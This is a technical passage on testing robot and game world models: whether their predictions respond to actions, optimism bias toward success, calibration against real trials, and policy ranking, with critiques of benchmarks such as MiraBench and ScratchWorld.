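Models such as STORM and Tiresias are designed to take the instruction as an input, so their frames will differ between instructions. The developer can then check whether the outcome also changes. For example, they could fix an action sequence in which the gripper opens too early, and generate 50 rollouts with the instruction "put the cup on the shelf" and 50 with "drop the cup". If the cup reaches the shelf more often under the first instruction, the model is using the instruction to predict the result of the same movement.

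### Changing only the actions

A model can pass the label test and still ignore the actions. To check for this, the developer keeps the history, label and noise fixed and tries different actions: standing still, actions from another task, and actions that are certain to fail. The shuffled-action ratio of Hansen and Wang shows whether the actions affect the prediction at all. But the generated arm may follow its commands while the object ends up on the shelf regardless, so the developer also has to score the object's final state, as Xu and colleagues did when they replayed failed actions.

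| Predicted success with working actions | Predicted success with failing actions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The predictions follow these actions |
| High | High | The model ignores the actions or has an optimism bias |
| Low | Low | The model cannot depict the task, or predicts failure for everything |
| Low | High | The actions may be out of step with the frames or have the wrong sign |

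For example, a developer might choose 20 starting scenes in which a robot can put a cup on a shelf. Each scene has one action sequence that works and a copy in which the gripper opens halfway through. The developer runs both on the robot and confirms that every copy makes it drop the cup. The model predicts success for 18 of the 20 working sequences and 9 of the 20 failing ones.

The model uses the actions, because its predicted success rate falls from 90 to 45 per cent. But it still predicts success for 45 per cent of failures. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate is 26 to 66 per cent, so the test shows a bias but does not measure it precisely. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because a model that wrongly predicts success for 14 per cent of failures would still get all 20 failures right about one time in 20.

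Adding rollouts from the same scenes does not replace adding scenes. Ten rollouts from each of 20 scenes would give 200 videos of failing actions, but if the model makes the same mistake every time in a scene, those videos contain little more information than one per scene.

Suppose the developer then retrains the model, and it makes four false predictions of success on the same 20 scenes. It corrects six of the nine old errors and makes one new one. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the seven changes would occur about one time in eight. With 60 scenes and the same proportions, the chance would be about one in 670.

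### MiraBench

*MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 model configurations, comparing their predictions for actions that work and actions that fail. Six configurations take motor commands and six take written instructions. Four of the motor-command configurations are versions of DreamDojo, a robot world model that learned from videos of people. They cover two model sizes, each with and without further training on recordings of a humanoid robot called GR-1. The other two are versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos with GR-1 training.

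The first of the benchmark's three levels covers physics. InternVL3-78B, a model that interprets images and text, compares pairs of frames and checks whether the object keeps its shape, material, size and colour, and whether it is still the same object after something blocks it from view. A separate program tracks moving objects and checks their acceleration.

The second level is action following. InternVL3-78B classifies whether the robot completed the task, based on 16 frames. Other scores measure damage to objects during the video and performance on unfamiliar data.

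The third level measures optimism bias. Yang and colleagues start from a successful action sequence and make one of six changes:

- weak grip: halve the left hand's commands for the last 60 per cent of the sequence
- early release: cut those commands to 2 per cent while the robot carries the object
- early timing: move the left hand's commands ahead of the arm's
- wobble: add an oscillation to both arms during contact
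- wrist tilt: turn both wrists by 0.8 radians (46 degrees)
- overshoot: scale up the left arm's approach by 30 per cent

InternVL3-78B then compares seven late frames from the changed rollout with the corresponding frames from the original. If at least four pairs look the same, the result counts as optimism bias. "Failures preserved" is the percentage of comparisons without this bias. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

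| Model | Input | Object consistency | Physical rules | Task completion | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 21.3 | 7.0 | 14 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 43.3 | 25.5 | 92 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 38.7 | 7.8 | 18 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 53.0 | 22.7 | 92 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 30.5 | 17.0 | 68 | 17.5 |
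| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 30.3 | 14.0 | 54 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 10.3 | 10.9 | 76 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 51.7 | 18.1 | 58 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 65.2 | 10.6 | 92 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 92.0 | 12.7 | 96 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Text | 77.2 | 10.3 | 70 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 85.7 | 14.6 | 100 | 35.9 |

Doing well on ordinary tasks did not make a model good at predicting failures. Kling completed every ordinary task but preserved only 36 per cent of failures. Training the smaller DreamDojo on GR-1 recordings raised its task completion from 14 to 92 per cent, but its failure score fell from 48.7 to 23.1. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training data that mostly show successes. Larger models were not reliably better either.

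However, the failure score measures whether the changed actions made a visible difference, not whether the model predicted failure. It counts a case as optimism bias even when the original and changed rollouts both fail in the same way, and it can count erratic variation between videos as a preserved failure. DreamDojo 2B rarely completed a task before GR-1 training, so its score of 48.7 is weak evidence that it could predict failures.

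Yang and colleagues also assume that every changed sequence fails, but they report no runs to confirm it. The same assumption was wrong for most of Xu and colleagues' changed sequences in simulation. Four of the six changes in MiraBench affect only the left arm or hand, so they would not cause a failure when the right hand performs the task.

Scores for models given text are not directly comparable with scores for models given joint commands. The text describes the failure, such as a robot releasing an apple before it reaches the crate, whereas the other models must predict the result from the commands. InternVL3-78B's labels matched human labels in 87.8 per cent of 294 cases overall, but it detected only a third of the Happy Horse cases that people had labelled as biased, so Happy Horse's score of 56.4 may be too high.

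The samples also seem small. Nearly all the failure scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 comparisons per model. If so, the interval around 48.7 runs from about 34 to 64, and the difference between 15.4 and 12.8 is a single comparison.

### Which failures the models missed

In an appendix on optimism bias, Yang and colleagues break down human judgements by how the actions were changed. The table gives the percentage of videos in which annotators saw full or mild bias.

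| Change | All | DreamDojo 2B | DreamDojo 14B | Happy Horse | Wan 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 73 | 50 | 92 | 100 | 50 |
| Wobble | 73 | 100 | 93 | 50 | 50 |
| Weak grip | 66 | 100 | 73 | 70 | 20 |
| Early release | 62 | 100 | 78 | 40 | 30 |
| Early timing | 50 | 0 | – | 100 | 100 |
| Wrist tilt | 35 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 0 |

A weaker grip may be hard for a model to detect because the hand follows almost the same path. But some of the figures of 0 and 100 probably come from only a few videos, since three of the models had about 30 fully annotated videos each.

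The appendix examples show why the original rollout matters. In one episode, Happy Horse generated the same successful video with and without the change, while in another it correctly predicted failure. In one DreamDojo 2B example, the task was completed through physically impossible contact both before and after the change. Wan 2.1 failed one task even with the original actions, so its failure after the change is not evidence for or against optimism bias.

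The figures from the human annotations also conflict with each other. The bias rate for Wan 2.1 is 50 per cent in the pilot study and 3.4 per cent in a later summary. For DreamDojo 2B, the rates are 23.3 and 83.3 per cent respectively. The annotations show that optimism bias is common, but they are not reliable enough to rank the models.

In another case, the instruction says that the robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails, but Wan 2.2 generates a video of the robot lifting it cleanly. All 16 sampled frames pass the check for damage to objects, so the video would get a perfect score on a test of visual quality. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a learned expectation of success overriding the instruction. The model may instead have misinterpreted the sentence. Because it received text rather than motor commands, the case also doesn't show how it would respond to commands for a movement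 that fails.

### Actions that should change little or nothing

A model could score well on failing actions by changing its predictions too readily. ScratchWorld therefore also tests whether a model predicts no change in the things that should stay the same. Lin and Zhang run a program, change one thing, such as the action or starting position, and run it again to get the correct outcome. In the apple game, if they move the basket further left before the key press, it misses the apple. The model should predict that the basket still moves but the score stays at 7.

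Among seven large language models that predicted the outcomes of such changes, Lin and Zhang report a trade-off between predicting real changes and leaving other values alone. A separate test of single actions illustrates both skills. It scores changed values by F1, which falls when a model misses a change or invents one. Without seeing the program, Kimi-K3 scored 27.3 per cent on changed values but got only 46 per cent of the 50 cases without a change right. Another model got all 50 of those cases right but scored zero on changed values. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on changed values, 30.0 per cent, and got 94 per cent of the unchanged cases right.

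Showing the models the program raised their F1 scores by 22 to 52 points, but the best still reached only 55.4 per cent, so missing rules were just part of the problem. These are language models answering prompts, not video predictors trained on actions, and the test of changed values has only 17 cases. The scoring method still applies to video predictors too. A developer should report cases with and without a change separately, so that a model can't score well by always predicting a change or always predicting none.

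### Comparing predicted and real success rates

Changing the actions shows whether the model responds to them, but checking whether its probabilities are right requires real trials. For each starting situation and action sequence, the developer generates several rollouts with the model and compares the predicted success rate with the rate in the real environment. They should do this separately for actions that the behaviour policy chose and actions from another source, such as a random choice among safe movements.

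The two comparisons can distinguish between causes of error. In the spoon example, the predictor without the task label is right about the operators' actions but wrong about a robot that doesn't know where the spoon is. In the diamond example, the extra successful clips make the predictor wrong about both players and agents.

| Example | Who chose the action | Predicted success (%) | Real success (%) |
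|---|---|---|---|
| Left drawer, spoon | Informed operator | 75 | 75 |
| Left drawer, spoon | Uninformed robot | 75 | 50 |
| Dig, diamond | Player | 70 | 10 |
| Dig, diamond | Agent | 70 | 10 |

A prediction error that appears only for new actions suggests confounding, although too little data on those actions could also cause it. If the error is about as large for the behaviour policy's own actions, that suggests success influenced which clips entered training. The behaviour policy's trials must include every attempt, because selecting them by success would hide this selection effect.

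For the spoon, 40 trials with the robot would usually be enough, because the standard error of a 50 per cent success rate would be about 8 points, compared with a gap of 25 points. The developer should use the same scoring method for real and generated videos, and test it on real videos first. Otherwise, a scoring mistake could look like a fault in the world model.

Predictions for the actions the planner chooses need their own comparison with outcomes. Suppose ten actions each succeed half the time, and the model's estimates are correct on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 65 per cent, so the chosen action will succeed less often than predicted, on average, even though the model has no overall bias. Testing a random sample of actions measures that bias, and testing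 the planner's choices as well shows the combined effect of all the model's errors in use.

### Ranking robot policies inside the model

A developer can also use a world model to compare policies before trying them on a robot. Each policy chooses actions based on the generated frames, and the developer counts how often it succeeds. The success rates may be wrong even when the ranking is right, so the developer should check each separately against real trials.

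Suppose policy A succeeds in 60 per cent of real trials and policy B in 40 per cent. If the world model predicts success for half of the trials that would really fail, its predicted success rates are 80 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B. The order is still correct, but the gap is halved, so the developer needs more rollouts to detect it.

The predicted order can reverse if the policies fail in different ways. If A fails only by missing grasps, which the model predicts correctly, its predicted success rate stays at 60 per cent. If B fails only by dropping objects, and the model always shows the object staying in the gripper, its predicted rate is 100 per cent. A useful check therefore includes policies that fail in different ways, not just successive versions of one policy. It also needs more than a few policies, because a random ranking is correct one time in six with three policies and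 one time in 24 with four.

### Better agents without better predictions

Skipping these tests because training with a world model produced a better agent is risky, as Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*. They trained a language model by rewarding it for predicting the next observation in ALFWorld's household tasks. In one control, they rewarded it for matching an observation from an unrelated step, and in another, a coin flip decided the reward. They then tested the agents' predictions and measured how often the agents completed a task in a single attempt.

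| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 |
| True next observation | 57.0 | 37.3 |
| Unrelated observation | 27.3 | 34.6 |
| Coin-flip reward | 52.8 | 30.4 |

The agent trained on unrelated observations made much worse predictions than the untrained agent but completed three times as many tasks. When the prompt didn't list the available actions, it also did better than the agent trained on true observations (14.5 against 9.0 per cent). All the trained agents considered alternatives more often than the untrained agent and got stuck repeating actions less often.

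These agents did not search through predicted futures, so wrong predictions would probably harm a planner more. Still, the results make Dreamer 4's higher success rates weaker evidence that its predictions are correct. One control would be to train another copy of its policy for just as long on imagined rollouts with shuffled rewards. Any improvement that remained could not come from correctly predicting which actions earn a reward.

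### Playing against the pattern of the data

A person can try actions that a scripted test leaves out. Hafner and colleagues gave a player 16 Minecraft tasks to carry out inside several world models. The tasks included digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back. The player knew the task, but the model received only a starting image and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.

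| World model | Memory (seconds) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 | 14 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | 1.6 | 5 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 1.6 | 0 of 16 |
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 | 0 of 16 |

In the large Oasis model, the player could place torches, fill a window with glass and open a door. Building failed because the model added large structures that the player had not built, a fault that Hafner and colleagues call "autocompletion". In Dreamer 4, the player could build a 3 × 3 wall of planks, and the model added nothing to it. Lucid's videos became incoherent or did not follow the player's actions.

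Masking the task label could not have prevented the autocompletion, since these models did not receive the player's task. If a model infers the task from the blocks already in view, those blocks cannot be hidden, because the predictor needs the history to draw the scene correctly.

A simple check is to place three blocks of a wall and then leave the controls alone. If the wall keeps growing, the model is predicting what players usually do next. If the wall stays the same until the player presses a key, and then several blocks appear at once, the model responds to the action but has not learned what one press does. Other checks are to remove a block just after placing it, leave a gap in the wall, or walk away from a tree with an axe in hand.

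The large gap between Dreamer 4 and Oasis is unlikely to be due to chance, but many of the 16 tasks are things that players often do. Completing them shows that the player can control the model, but it is weaker evidence that the model will follow unusual actions. A player who wants to succeed can also keep trying until the video shows the right result. So besides counting completed tasks, the developer should have someone compare each video with the key presses and count the events that no action caused. This person shouldn't know which model made each video.
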